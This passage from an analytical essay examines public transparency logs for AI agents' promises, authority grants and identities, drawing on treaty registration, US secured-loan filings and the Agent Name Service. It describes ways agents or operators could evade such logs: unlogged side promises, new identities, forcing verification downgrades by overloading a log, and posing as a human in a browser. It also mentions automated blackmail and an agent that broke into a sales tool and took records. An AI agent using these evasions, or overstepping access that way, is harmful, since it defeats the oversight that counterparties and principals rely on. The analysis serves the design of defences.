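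Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader chose S will treat a report of C as an error and choose S anyway. The leader can exploit this by choosing C and collecting 6.40. There is therefore no equilibrium in which the leader always chooses S, and in the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both choose C.

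van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on ruling out random choices. If the players may randomise, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader chooses S 99% of the time. The follower answers a report of C with C about half the time, which is enough to discourage the leader from cheating more often.

The experiment supported van Damme and Hurkens. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. A log with an occasional error or delay could therefore still make commitments worthwhile, at least among people with some practice.

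The cost of checking an agent's commitments may matter more than noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's choice removes the value of commitment, though that value can return when players are not perfectly rational. A sawmill that is sure the agent never overspends has no reason to pay for a check, and if it doesn't check, the agent can overspend. Sawmills can avoid this by using software that rejects any promise without a recent proof of the remaining budget, much as browsers reject certificates without SCTs.

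### Side promises, new identities and conditions

The agent can still promise sawmill D $40,000 in a private email. That promise wouldn't count against those in the log, but the agent might still pay D first and leave nothing for A. A could then use the log as good evidence in a lawsuit, but the log couldn't replace the money. If the sawmills care more about being paid than about having proof, they need escrow.

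An agent could also escape its promises by taking a new identity. PeerReview assumes that each computer has a certified identity, because otherwise a computer caught cheating could return under another name. Attaching promises to the budget partly solves this. If the furniture maker replaces its purchasing agent, the new agent draws on the same budget and the old promises still count. But the furniture maker could register the same $100,000 under two names, so someone independent, such as its bank, would have to confirm that each budget is backed by separate money.

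Conditional promises are harder to add up. Suppose the furniture maker is bidding for a hotel contract, and its agent promises A $60,000 if the bid succeeds and B $60,000 if it fails. These promises total $120,000, but the agent will never owe both, so adding them would show a conflict that doesn't exist. A program could instead check every possible outcome, but twenty independent yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million combinations. Counting each conditional promise in full is simpler, but it blocks some harmless deals.

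Someone also has to decide whether a condition has been met. A program can check a payment on a blockchain, but it needs an outside source to find out who won the hotel contract. The signature must cover the condition as well as the promise. An earlier version of *The Agent Record* had a similar problem. The proposal lets one agent dispute another's claim and say what would make it withdraw the dispute, but in that version the signature didn't cover the withdrawal condition or identify the disputed claim.

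Despite these difficulties, conditional promises are among the most useful. Chan and co-authors suggest that agents could promise to avoid a risky activity as long as others do the same. For example, agents that develop AI could agree not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. A shared log would let each participant see who else had signed, but participants would need other evidence to tell whether the others had kept their promises.

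### Threats and price-fixing

Credible commitments can also support threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that some commitment devices could enable automated blackmail. An agent might threaten to publish stolen files unless the victim pays, and show that it cannot call off the publication. The victim would then have less reason to think refusing might work.

A log alone adds little to such a threat, because it doesn't make the agent follow through, and police can use a signed threat in a public log as evidence. The danger comes from combining the log with automatic enforcement. Log operators could reduce this danger by accepting only certain kinds of commitment, such as payments and deliveries, although a blackmailer could use another system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also recommends research into limiting agents' power to commit themselves, and into ways of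 building trust that don't depend on commitment devices.

Public records can also help sellers keep prices high, as a Danish case shows. In the early 1990s, Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging more than a quarter of the list price. In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish the prices individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete, using invoices from 18 plants. It hoped buyers would shop around and drive prices down.

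Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that average prices for the published grades instead rose by 15–20% within a year. The increase from January to October 1994 was 19%, while consumer prices rose by 1.9% over roughly the same period. Around Aarhus, prices rose by 20–25% between April and July. Firms there had charged up to 30% above or below the average, but by the end of the study the difference was about 2–4%.

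The likely explanation is that a secret discount wins customers until rivals find out. Once the Council published each firm's prices, rivals could see and match discounts, so firms had less to gain from offering them.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level. A capacity shortage in 1994 was unlikely, because plants had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when production was more than 50% higher. The price of cement, the main raw material, fell. In a working-paper version, Albaek and colleagues add that various grades whose prices the Council did not publish moved in price in line with the general price level.

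Albaek and colleagues had only seven observations for each plant, none from before January 1994, and no comparable region where the Council had not published prices. Even so, publication explains the sudden rise and the convergence in Aarhus better than the alternatives do. The Council decided in December 1996 to stop publishing the prices.

The firms could not easily have produced this information themselves because, as Albaek and colleagues point out, a firm giving secret discounts would have a reason to lie to its trade association about its prices. The Council avoided this problem by using invoices, and a log of signed price promises would avoid it too. A log could also reveal a discount within minutes, whereas the Danish figures usually appeared about three months late.

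To avoid the budget conflict, Sawmill C needs only the total that the agent has already promised, not the other sawmills' prices. The log could hide names and prices as long as someone could still verify the total, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof. But even the total reveals something useful to a sawmill, because it would learn that the furniture maker has, say, $20,000 left to spend.

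## Treaty registration and secured-loan filings as precedents

The shared log of timber promises relied on two rules that cryptography cannot supply. A promise binds the agent only once it is in the log, and earlier entries take priority over later ones. Both rules have precedents in law. From 1920, a treaty signed by a member of the League of Nations was not supposed to be binding until it was registered. In the United States, when a borrower pledges the same machine to two lenders, the law generally ranks the lenders by when they filed a public notice.

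### Treaties that did not bind until registered

After the First World War, many people blamed secret alliances for the fighting. Article 18 of the Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty, therefore required members to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, which would publish it. *Legal Effect of Unregistered Treaties in Practice* quotes the penalty for not registering as one of the article's innovations: "no such treaty or international engagement shall be binding until so registered". The British government read this literally. In 1927 the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told a member of Parliament that a League member had to register a treaty before it was binding, according to UK Parliament's *League of Nations Treaties Registered*.

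This rule gives a reluctant party a way out of its promise. Suppose the furniture maker's agent promises to buy $40,000 of timber from sawmill A, and the price of timber falls the next day. If an unlogged promise is void, the agent can escape the purchase by keeping the promise out of the log. Sawmill A can prevent this by submitting the signed promise itself, but it will lose the sale if it forgets.

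The United Nations kept the duty to register treaties but softened the penalty for failing to do so. Under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, members must register treaties "as soon as possible", and a party to an unregistered treaty may not invoke it before any UN organ. *Obligation to Register Treaties and International Agreements with the United Nations* calls this a "milder sanction". The treaty still binds, and a wronged state can still retaliate lawfully or sue in any court or tribunal outside the UN that has jurisdiction. *Theory and practice of treaty registration*, an older study that went online in 2009, found no case in which a UN organ applied the penalty or a party even asked for it.

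### Qatar v. Bahrain

On 25 December 1990, the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha. Under the minutes, Saudi Arabia had until May 1991 to mediate a long-running dispute between Bahrain and Qatar over islands, shoals and their sea boundary. After that, the parties could take the matter to the International Court of Justice, a UN organ. Qatar applied to register the minutes with the UN in June 1991, over Bahrain's objection, and took the case to the Court on 8 July.

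Bahrain replied that the minutes were only a record of talks. If Qatar had thought they were a treaty, Bahrain argued, it would not have waited six months to register them. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), holding that a treaty registered late or not at all "remains no less binding upon the parties". Bahrain's foreign minister stated that he had meant to sign only a political understanding. The judges thought this irrelevant because he had signed a text that listed commitments. They found by 15 votes to 1 that the minutes were an international agreement.

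The registration rule may still have had some effect. Qatar left the minutes unregistered for half a year, then applied in the weeks before it sued, when a state would start to worry about being unable to invoke them. But registration just before a lawsuit helps only its parties. A third country negotiating with Bahrain in the spring of 1991 would not have found the minutes in the register. Sawmill C would be in the same position if A could wait until a dispute arose before logging its promise.

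### An unknown number of missing treaties

Nobody knows what share of treaties goes unregistered. The United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2017) acknowledges that a significant number of treaties in force are missing from the register and that it cannot establish how many treaties exist. Aust, in *Registration and publication*, also says that many are never registered. A public log for AI agents would have the same problem, because the rate of omission cannot be calculated without a total.

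By 2020 the register held more than 73,000 treaties. Of those registered between 2009 and 2019, the group of Western European and other states accounted for 61%, and the African group, which has 54 of the UN's 193 members, for 5%, according to the United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2020). African states may sign fewer treaties, but the 2017 report also suggests that some governments may not know about the duty to register or may lack the staff to carry it out.

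Late publication is easier to measure. The Secretariat usually registers a treaty in the month after it arrives, then has to translate it into English and French before publishing it in the UN Treaty Series, the official printed collection. Treaties arrive in about 100 languages.

| | April 2017 | May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest volume covers treaties registered in | January 2012 | December 2013 |
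| Delay | 5 years 3 months | 6 years 5 months |
| Translation requests waiting | 862 | 3,665 |
| Pages waiting | 16,651 | 24,979 |

Member states have called a publication delay of about a year reasonable. In December 2023, the UN General Assembly's *Strengthening and promoting the international treaty framework* still described the backlog as significant. The backlog does less harm than it appears to, because the Secretariat puts most treaties online in their original languages soon after registering them. Still, designers of agent logs should avoid putting a human task between submission and publication.

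If a new treaty depends on an older one that nobody has registered, the UN Secretariat holds the new one back and asks for the missing one. Switzerland, which joined the UN in 2002, complained that this had held up many of its treaties. It proposed changing the rule to let them through, but in *Statement by Mr Nathaniel Khng*, Khng (2025), a Singaporean diplomat coordinating talks on the subject, described the review of the regulations as complete.

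A log of authority grants faces the same choice when a haulage agent submits a grant that depends on an unlogged grant from the furniture maker. Rejecting the submission is annoying for the party that is trying to comply, but for grants it's probably right, because nobody can check the haulage agent's authority without the earlier grant.

Governments can also keep an agreement off the register by changing its form. *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* describes lawyers who urged their governments to register treaties but also used their drafting skills to help keep some agreements secret. Agreements that aren't legally binding don't have to be registered. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* covers more than 3,000 such agreements made by the United States, which had not systematically disclosed them to the public. Many were probably made nonbinding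 for innocent reasons. An agent could similarly avoid logging a commitment by telling sawmill C that it "expects" to buy $40,000 of timber, which C would be wise not to treat as a promise.

### One saw pledged twice

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has enacted, governs loans secured on movable property. The lender and borrower sign a security agreement, which lets the lender take and sell the property if the borrower defaults. This contract stays private. To protect its claim against other creditors, the lender files a short notice called a financing statement, usually with an office of the state in which the borrower is incorporated. Under section 9-502, the notice needs little more than this:

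```
debtor           Furniture Example, Inc.
secured party    First Bank
collateral       one panel saw, serial number 4471
```

The notice doesn't give the loan amount, interest rate or repayment date. Section 9-504 even allows "all assets" as a description of the collateral.

Under Section 9-322, each lender's priority generally dates from when it filed a notice or "perfected" its claim, whichever came first. Perfecting a claim means completing every step needed to make it effective against other creditors. For a saw, that normally takes a signed agreement, a loan and a filed notice. A lender can also perfect by taking possession of the property, as a pawnbroker does.

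Suppose the furniture maker owns a saw worth $80,000 and asks a bank for a loan. With the furniture maker's permission, the bank files a notice on 2 March, before deciding whether to lend. On 9 March a finance company lends $50,000 against the same saw and files its own notice. The bank lends $60,000 on 16 March. In the autumn the furniture maker stops paying both lenders, and the saw sells for $80,000.

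The bank takes its $60,000 first, and the finance company gets the remaining $20,000, even though it lent its money a week earlier. The bank would win even if it had known about the other loan. The results change with the filings, leaving aside interest and the costs of the sale:

| Notices filed | Bank receives | Finance company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bank 2 March, finance company 9 March | $60,000 | $20,000 |
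| Finance company 9 March, bank 16 March | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| None | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| None, and the furniture maker goes bankrupt | A share with the other creditors | A share with the other creditors |

If neither lender files, the finance company wins because its claim on the saw arose first. If the furniture maker goes bankrupt, however, the trustee who collects its property can set aside both unfiled claims, and the money from the saw is shared among the creditors. Both contracts still bind the furniture maker, but they may then be worth only a few cents on the dollar. This risk is the main reason lenders file.

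If the finance company had searched the files on 9 March, it would have found the bank's notice and could have refused to lend or asked the bank to rank behind it. But a search can miss a recent notice, because a notice counts from the moment the filing office receives it, and the office has up to two business days to index it. Careful lenders therefore file first, then search again once their own notice appears in the index, before lending the money. Sawmill C takes the same precaution when it waits for a checkpoint that covers its own entry.

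The law also deliberately allows one gap in the record. Under section 9-324, a seller who supplies equipment on credit can file up to 20 days after the buyer receives it and still outrank lenders who filed earlier. Those lenders are no worse off than before, because the seller has added new equipment to the business. But a lender who searches during those 20 days may find no filing even though the seller has a claim to the equipment.

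### False notices and a mistaken release

The filing office does not check that a loan exists. Section 9-520 allows it to refuse a notice only for certain defects, such as a missing name or an unpaid fee. Borrowers no longer sign the notice. They must authorise it, but the office cannot tell whether they did.

People with a grudge have exploited this. The New York Times reported in 2013 on a Minnesota couple who lost their home to foreclosure and then filed more than $250 billion in liens and other claims against a sheriff, county attorneys and other officials. The sheriff found out when he tried to refinance his house. A court sentenced the couple to 23 months in prison.

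An unauthorised notice has no legal force under section 9-510, but a lender who finds one can't tell that it is false. The model law gives victims only weak remedies. They can file a statement that the notice is wrong, which is added to the records but doesn't cancel the notice, and can claim $500 on top of any actual losses. Some states also let officials reject or remove suspicious notices, and others offer victims a quick court hearing. The Court Security Improvement Act of 2007 made it a federal crime, with up to ten years in prison, to file false liens against federal judges and officials over their official work.

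If officials can reject notices, they will sometimes reject a genuine one, and the lender may lose its priority over other creditors. Section 9-516 reduces this risk by treating a wrongly refused notice as filed. However, this protection doesn't apply against later lenders who reasonably relied on the notice's absence, and those are the lenders the first lender wanted protection from.

The UN Secretariat checks submissions more closely, considering whether each document is a treaty and requiring a certified copy with all its annexes. But the United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat* explains that registration doesn't make a treaty of a document that wasn't one already. Readers of an agent log would need a similar warning, because they could easily mistake an official-looking entry for an approved one.

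A log of commitments could block most malicious entries, without judging whether they are true, by accepting only promises signed with the promising agent's key. The Minnesota couple could not have signed with the sheriff's key, but they could have registered a new key in his name, so this protection depends on how well identities are checked.

A signed record can still contain a mistake. In October 2008, General Motors was paying off a financing arrangement of about $300 million, and its lawyers prepared three statements to end the lenders' notices. One statement mistakenly covered a separate $1.5 billion loan arranged by JPMorgan. Neither the companies nor their law firms noticed, and the statement was filed. General Motors went bankrupt the following June. In *In re Motors Liquidation Company* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the release was effective because JPMorgan had authorised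 the filing, even though it never meant to give up that security.

Sawmill A could make the same mistake when it signs the entry releasing the $40,000 of the agent's budget promised to it. The log could require the release to repeat the promise's number and amount, and reject it if either doesn't match. It could also alert A and delay the release by a day. Both precautions are simple, and the log operator wouldn't need to understand the timber trade to apply them.

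### Void, unenforceable or last in line

Suppose a furniture maker's agent has a budget of $100,000 and has promised $40,000 each to sawmills A, B and C, but the promise to A was never logged. Under the League's rule, A has no claim. B and C can rely completely on the log, but the furniture maker doesn't have to keep a promise its agent signed.

Under a version of the UN's rule, A's promise would be binding, but a forum such as a marketplace's dispute service would refuse to consider it until A logged it. A could then do what Qatar did and log it just before filing a complaint. By then B and C would have cut their timber, so the entry would come too late to warn them.

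The lending rule works better here. The promise to A binds the furniture maker from the moment the agent signs it, but A ranks behind everyone whose promise is in the log. B and C get their $40,000 each, and A gets the remaining $20,000 and a claim for the rest. A therefore has a strong reason to log its promise at once, C can trust the log, and the agent gains nothing by hiding an entry. The rule suggested earlier, under which an unlogged promise doesn't bind at all, is stricter than the budget problem requires.

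Priority only helps when several parties want a share of the same thing. If the agent promises to buy oak only from A, and then promises to buy it only from B, a court can use their ranking to decide whom to favour, but the agent still has to break one promise. A pledge by AI developers not to build systems above a certain capability has no competing claimants, so nobody would lose priority by leaving it unlogged. Such pledges resemble treaties more than loans, and the record of treaty registration is not very encouraging.

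Whether to publish the full text depends on who the readers are. The League wanted the public to see treaties in order to reduce distrust between countries, so a bare notice would have defeated the purpose. A lending notice warns the next lender, who can ask for the details. Under Section 9-210, the borrower can demand a statement of what it owes, and the lender must normally respond within 14 days. For timber, a notice would keep prices from rival sawmills, which matters given the Danish concrete case. The entry could also carry a hash of the full promise, so that A and the agent couldn't change it undetected before showing it to C. With only a notice, though, C would have to ask A and B for signed statements of the amounts.

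### Borrowers and states that can be found

Lenders can search secured-loan filings reliably because they know which name to look up and where. The name on a notice must match the company's public incorporation record, and a misspelling that the filing office's standard search doesn't catch makes the notice ineffective. Each company also has one home state for these filings. An agent can change its key, so a business dealing with one, such as a sawmill, would have to file the agent's promises under the principal's name, which few of the agent registries check. If an anonymous owner of a blockchain token breaks a promise, the sawmill has nobody to sue, so having filed first doesn't help it.

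States are easy to identify, but a court cannot simply summon them. Qatar and Bahrain spent years arguing over whether Bahrain had agreed to appear. Most treaties keep working because there are fewer than 200 countries and they expect to deal with each other again. A sawmill can't assume that an agent it has never met expects to deal with it again.

The number of filings also affects how closely a registrar can review them. The United Nations counted an average of just over 1,400 registrations a year in the decade to 2017, few enough for lawyers to consider whether each document is a treaty. A single busy purchasing agent could make more promises than that in a day, so any legal consequence of not logging a promise would have to depend on tests that a program can apply, such as whether the entry names a budget, an amount and an expiry date.

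The greatest difference is in what the creditor can seize. A lender with first priority can send someone to collect a panel saw, but the agent's budget is money in an account, which it can spend before anyone reads the log. American law already addresses this problem in business lending. A lender that wants a bank account as its original security can't rely on a filed notice and must have control of the account, for example through an agreement that the bank will follow the lender's instructions. Sawmills that want to be sure of their $40,000 would need something similar, such as a bank that checks the log before it releases the money.

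## Who would submit entries, and who could refuse an unlogged agent

Much of the case for agent logs rests on a comparison with Certificate Transparency (CT). According to this argument, CT works because a few browser makers can reject unlogged certificates with little harm to themselves, and certificate authorities (CAs) log their certificates because customers couldn't use them otherwise. For agent logs to work the same way, somebody has to refuse unlogged agents as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. A bank would play this role if it checked the log before releasing a sawmill's money.

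Browser makers can easily refuse unlogged certificates, for reasons that may not apply to agents. The browser receives the certificate before it shows the page, usually with the logs' signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) inside, so it can check every site without contacting anyone else. If the check fails, visitors tend to blame the website, whose owner can usually get a new certificate within minutes. Apple, Google and Mozilla ask for the same number of SCTs, so the owner gains little by telling visitors to switch browsers.

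Certificate authorities (CAs) have other reasons to log besides pressure from browsers. Fina logged its unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 even though Chrome, Apple and Mozilla could not pressure it to. Logging takes very little effort, and an honest CA may do it out of habit. Browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates matters when a CA intends to cheat.

A register can work without anyone turning away those who don't file. American lenders can lend without filing a notice, but they file because an unfiled claim ranks behind a filed one. Whether agent logs could work this way depends on who gains from each kind of entry.

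### Who gains from an entry and who gains from a gap

| Entry | Who holds the information | Who gains if it is logged | Who gains if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent operator and the authority that checked the application | Honest operators, and counterparties | Impostors, and operators that change their software quietly |
| Authority grant | The principal, or a service that issues grants for it | Principals looking for forged grants, and counterparties | Forgers, and principals who want to keep their purchasing private |
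| Receipt | The counterparty or agent operator that signs it | The principal | Whichever company made the mistake |
| Commitment | Both sides | The side that received the promise | An agent that has promised too much, or two sides agreeing a secret discount |

Commitments need an enforcer least, because sawmills will log the promises they receive if unlogged ones rank last.

Honest operators have some reason to register their agents' identities, and the Agent Name Service (ANS) is meant to give them more. In the April draft by Courtney and colleagues, independent scoring services read the log and rate agents. An operator can raise its score by supplying optional information, such as a company code or a description of the agent that others can check against the log. This helps only if customers choose agents by their scores, and an impostor with a convincing name may succeed without a score.

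Getting companies to log grants is harder. The furniture maker would like everyone else to log theirs, but logging its own would show rivals where it buys timber. A forger won't log anything voluntarily, so searching the log for forgeries is of little use unless sawmills refuse agents whose grants aren't in it.

A service can't refuse an agent for lacking a receipt, because the receipt doesn't exist until the agent has acted. Instead, the agent's owner has to press the service to log receipts. The furniture maker could tell its agent to use only services that do so, or hold back part of each payment until the receipt appears. A large company with thousands of agents might get its suppliers to agree to that, but a small furniture maker probably couldn't. No service was issuing Sello receipts when Figuera published the design.

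### Seven candidates for the browser's place

The counterparty, such as a sawmill taking an agent's order, is the obvious candidate to refuse an unlogged agent, because it sees each request and any credentials the agent chooses to present. But if the sawmill refuses, it loses a sale, and another sawmill may take the order.

How much business a shop would lose is uncertain. Loosemore cites a 4,700% rise in visits to US shops through links from generative AI services in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base. Most of these visitors were people doing research, and they were less likely than others to buy. A shop could have turned agents away that summer with little effect on its sales, but that may soon change.

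A shop also has less legal power to refuse an agent than it might expect. Amazon had obtained a preliminary injunction that stopped the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from buying things for users on its site, but a US federal appeals court lifted it on 4 August 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of hacking laws. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be accessing the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according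 to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Rijo's conclusion that no statute lets retailers bar such traffic goes further than an early ruling on hacking law. Lifting an injunction against Perplexity also doesn't require Amazon to serve Perplexity's agent, and a shop may still be able to block an agent it recognises. But a shop that accepts only logged agents can't count on hacking law when an unlogged one gets in.

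Model providers are fewer than shops, and each serves many agents. A provider sees the text an agent's software sends to the model and the actions the model proposes in reply, but not whether the software carries them out. It can close a customer's account, but it then loses that customer to a competitor. One account may also serve hundreds of agents with different principals. A provider can neither monitor nor cut off an operator that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

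A cloud host knows less, because it can see who rents a machine and where the machine's traffic goes, but most of that traffic is encrypted and an agent looks much like any other program. To find unlogged agents, the host would have to inspect its customers' software, and many customers would leave. It would still miss agents running on office laptops. Model providers and cloud hosts are better placed to shut down an agent once somebody has identified it than to find one themselves.

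Payment networks resemble browsers most closely, because there are few of them, they see each payment before it goes through, and a shop can't easily do without them. A network could require proof of a logged grant with every payment an agent makes, perhaps attached to a signed mandate of the kind Google's payment protocol uses. Each payment it declined by mistake would cost it a fee and annoy the buyer and the seller. The requirement would also miss agents that use a card saved in someone's browser and agents that never pay for anything, such as the one that broke into WorkOS's sales tool and took records.

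Recipients of blockchain payments can already make such a check themselves. Dynamic, a digital wallet provider, documents how a recipient can look up an agent's ANS name and check its certificate against the log before accepting its signature. The check is optional, so an agent without an ANS name can still pay anyone who skips it.

A marketplace for apps or tools could refuse to list an unlogged agent and lose only one listing. Under ANS, when enough independent monitors report that an agent's public records no longer match its log entry, the registration authority checks the evidence and logs a "suppression" event. Directories that follow the log then remove the agent. But anyone who knows the agent's address can still reach it, and an agent that never registered has no entry to suppress. The Agent Directory Service, one of the directories that the Linux Foundation points to, supports ANS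 identity verification, but that doesn't oblige it to exclude unregistered agents.

An insurer could refuse to cover damage done by unlogged agents. This would give a solvent, law-abiding software company a good reason to log, but not someone who plans to steal $50,000 and vanish, because that person wouldn't buy insurance. The insurer would also lose some premiums to less demanding competitors, and it wouldn't see an agent's dealings until someone made a claim.

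The state sees little of this traffic, but it can order banks, shops and operators to act. It would struggle to enforce those orders on operators abroad, unless it also binds the services their agents call. Courtney and colleagues expect verifiable agent identity to become mandatory, and cite the EU AI Act's disclosure rules and a US consultation in early 2026. But a duty to disclose that a system is an AI is far less demanding than a duty to refuse agents that aren't in a log.

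The strictest logging rule that applies to many agents in 2026 is probably CT, which covers the website certificates that ANS agents use. But the software that connects to an agent is often not a browser and may not check whether the certificate was logged.

### Bronze, Silver and Gold in the Agent Name Service

The April draft of ANS leaves enforcement to the client, meaning the software that connects to an agent. For example, when the furniture maker's agent is about to pay the sawmill's agent, it checks only the sawmill's website certificate at the Bronze level. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint that the sawmill publishes in the DNS, a technique called DANE. This requires DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records. At Gold, it also confirms that the sawmill's registration is in the log.

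The client chooses a level to suit the risk, so two clients may check the same agent differently. Only Gold involves the log. An operator that has never heard of ANS can pass Bronze with any valid website certificate, and Silver by adding a fingerprint to a domain that uses DNSSEC.

Suppose the furniture maker wants Gold for every payment above $10,000. If the sawmill's agent has attached a registration receipt to its published description, the client can check the receipt without contacting the log. Otherwise, the client has to fetch the receipt. If it can't reach the log, it falls back to the website certificate and DANE, and records the downgrade. If the domain also doesn't use DNSSEC, the client can't do the DANE check, so it is left with only the Bronze check of the website certificate.

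An impostor could exploit this by registering nothing, attaching no receipt, and overloading the log's server just before the payment. The client would treat the missing registration as an ordinary outage. Its record of the downgrade would help the furniture maker find out what went wrong, but only after the money was gone.

Chrome avoids this problem because the SCTs arrive with the website's certificate or connection, so Chrome can check them even when a log is down. It stops enforcing CT when its list of logs is too old, but an attacker would have to block Chrome's updates for ten weeks to exploit that. ANS clients could be almost as strict if they refused any agent that didn't supply its own registration receipt.

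Some ANS software is already stricter than the draft. The software library *ans-verify 0.1.5* rejects an agent on any error by default, although a developer can let it accept a saved log record up to a chosen age. The library's sample code, in *ans verify*, reports an unregistered agent separately from a failed check, so the developer has to decide whether to deal with that agent. The Agent Name Service project likewise tells developers on its home page that applications "still decide what a peer may do".

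By default, the library also accepts any log server named in the agent's own DNS records, although developers can restrict it to a list of trusted servers. Without that list, an impostor with a look-alike domain could direct the client to a fake log. Browsers come with a list of approved logs, which is a less visible but equally necessary part of enforcement.

ANS does give services one firm way to refuse an agent. The sawmill's agent can drop the connection if a calling agent doesn't present an ANS identity certificate. But in the draft's procedure, the sawmill's agent checks that certificate against the private CA that issued it and doesn't consult the log, so an agent with a valid certificate that the authority had failed to log would get through.

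### An agent in a person's own browser

All these checks depend on the service knowing that it is dealing with an agent. A browser can detect when a website has no SCTs, but an agent without an ID looks like a person to the sawmill's web shop, which has to serve people even though they have no agent IDs.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents. Only seven published stable browser identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six used identifiers resembling Chrome's and home or local network connections, so their traffic looked human. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. More agents have probably started signing since, because Loosemore wrote in August 2026 that some cloud-based agents now sign their traffic. But signing is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (2026), which examines ways to recognise browsing agents, calls voluntary schemes ineffective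 because some agents don't identify themselves.

If an employee of the furniture maker logs in to the sawmill's web shop and lets an agent take over the browser, the sawmill sees a known customer ordering boards from the usual computer. The order would go through even if the sawmill required every agent to have a logged identity and a logged grant.

The sawmill could look for mouse movements or timing that seem mechanical. Loosemore thinks this can sometimes reveal automation but can't reliably show whether the customer authorised it. This check would also flag some people by mistake, such as customers who use assistive software. A browser maker could mark an agent's clicks, but Chromium, the code Chrome is built on, is open source, so an agent operator can build a browser that omits the mark.

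If a business turns away every declared agent that isn't in a log, operators have a reason to stop declaring their agents. A protocol from Trusted Shops, which certifies online shops, creates a similar incentive. Services that follow it must accept requests from agents that don't identify themselves but reject any request with an invalid identity token, so an agent with a faulty token would do better to send none. Accepting unidentified agents keeps these services open to everyone, but it means they can't enforce identification by refusing access.

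They could reward it, though. The sawmill might let logged agents place larger orders or make more requests per minute, so an agent posing as a person would miss out on those higher limits. The spending caps and fresh confirmations that Loosemore recommends work whether a person or an agent is clicking, as does a way to undo the result, and none of these requires a public log.

### When a few strict counterparties are enough

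A log can be useful without covering every agent. A bank or a large supplier might insist on logged agents even if most shops don't, because its losses from a bad transaction are much larger than its profit from a good one.

Suppose the sawmill makes $200 on a $1,000 order and loses the $800 it spent on timber if the buyer never pays. If refused customers don't come back, the sawmill saves money by turning away unlogged agents only when more than one in five of them is fraudulent. Now suppose a bank earns $25 on a $50,000 transfer and has to refund the whole amount if the transfer is fraudulent. The bank saves money by refusing unlogged agents when more than about one in 2,000 of their transfers is fraudulent. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is realistic enough to explain why a bank might insist on a log entry long before a sawmill would.

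A few strict banks could also make it easier for other businesses to refuse unregistered agents. Once the furniture maker has registered its agent to satisfy its bank, showing the same entry to a sawmill takes almost no extra effort. As more honest agents register, the sawmill loses fewer sales by refusing unregistered ones.

This works only if registration keeps frauds out. The look-alike supplier described earlier could probably get an ANS entry, so the bank would have to insist on one tied to a company whose identity someone had verified.

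The strict party must also control what the attacker wants. A thief refused by one sawmill can try the next, so the first sawmill's caution protects only itself. But the furniture maker's money can leave its account only through its bank. The bank could refuse any large payment unless it came with a logged grant or the account holder confirmed that payment on a separate device. An agent posing as the furniture maker's owner in a browser would then need the owner to approve the payment.

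## The EU AI Act's logs and public database compared with a transparency log

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to keep records on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, even if no customer would insist on them. Companies that make or use these systems must keep automatic logs, and the makers must also register many of the systems in a largely public database. Neither is a transparency log, because the automatic logs are private and the database's rules don't prevent entries from being changed without a trace.

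An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties before they took effect. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. No company has to keep the automatic logs until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Which agents are high-risk

The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work. If the furniture maker rents an agent from a software company to sort job applications, the software company is the provider and the furniture maker is the deployer.

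The definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* describe an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and produces outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. AI agents easily fit that description, but whether they are high-risk depends on what they are for. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* gives hiring tools, credit scoring and border control as examples. AI that keeps certain regulated products safe, such as lifts and medical devices, can also be high-risk.

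Buying timber is not on the list, so the Act would not have required a log in any of the disputes over orders, payments and promises described so far. The Act therefore can't replace the proposed logs for most of what agents do.

Some systems on the list are exempt under Article 6(3) because they pose no significant risk. A program that only puts applications into a standard format would probably qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so an agent that scores applicants and rejects the weakest is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines give more examples and were open for comment until 23 June 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

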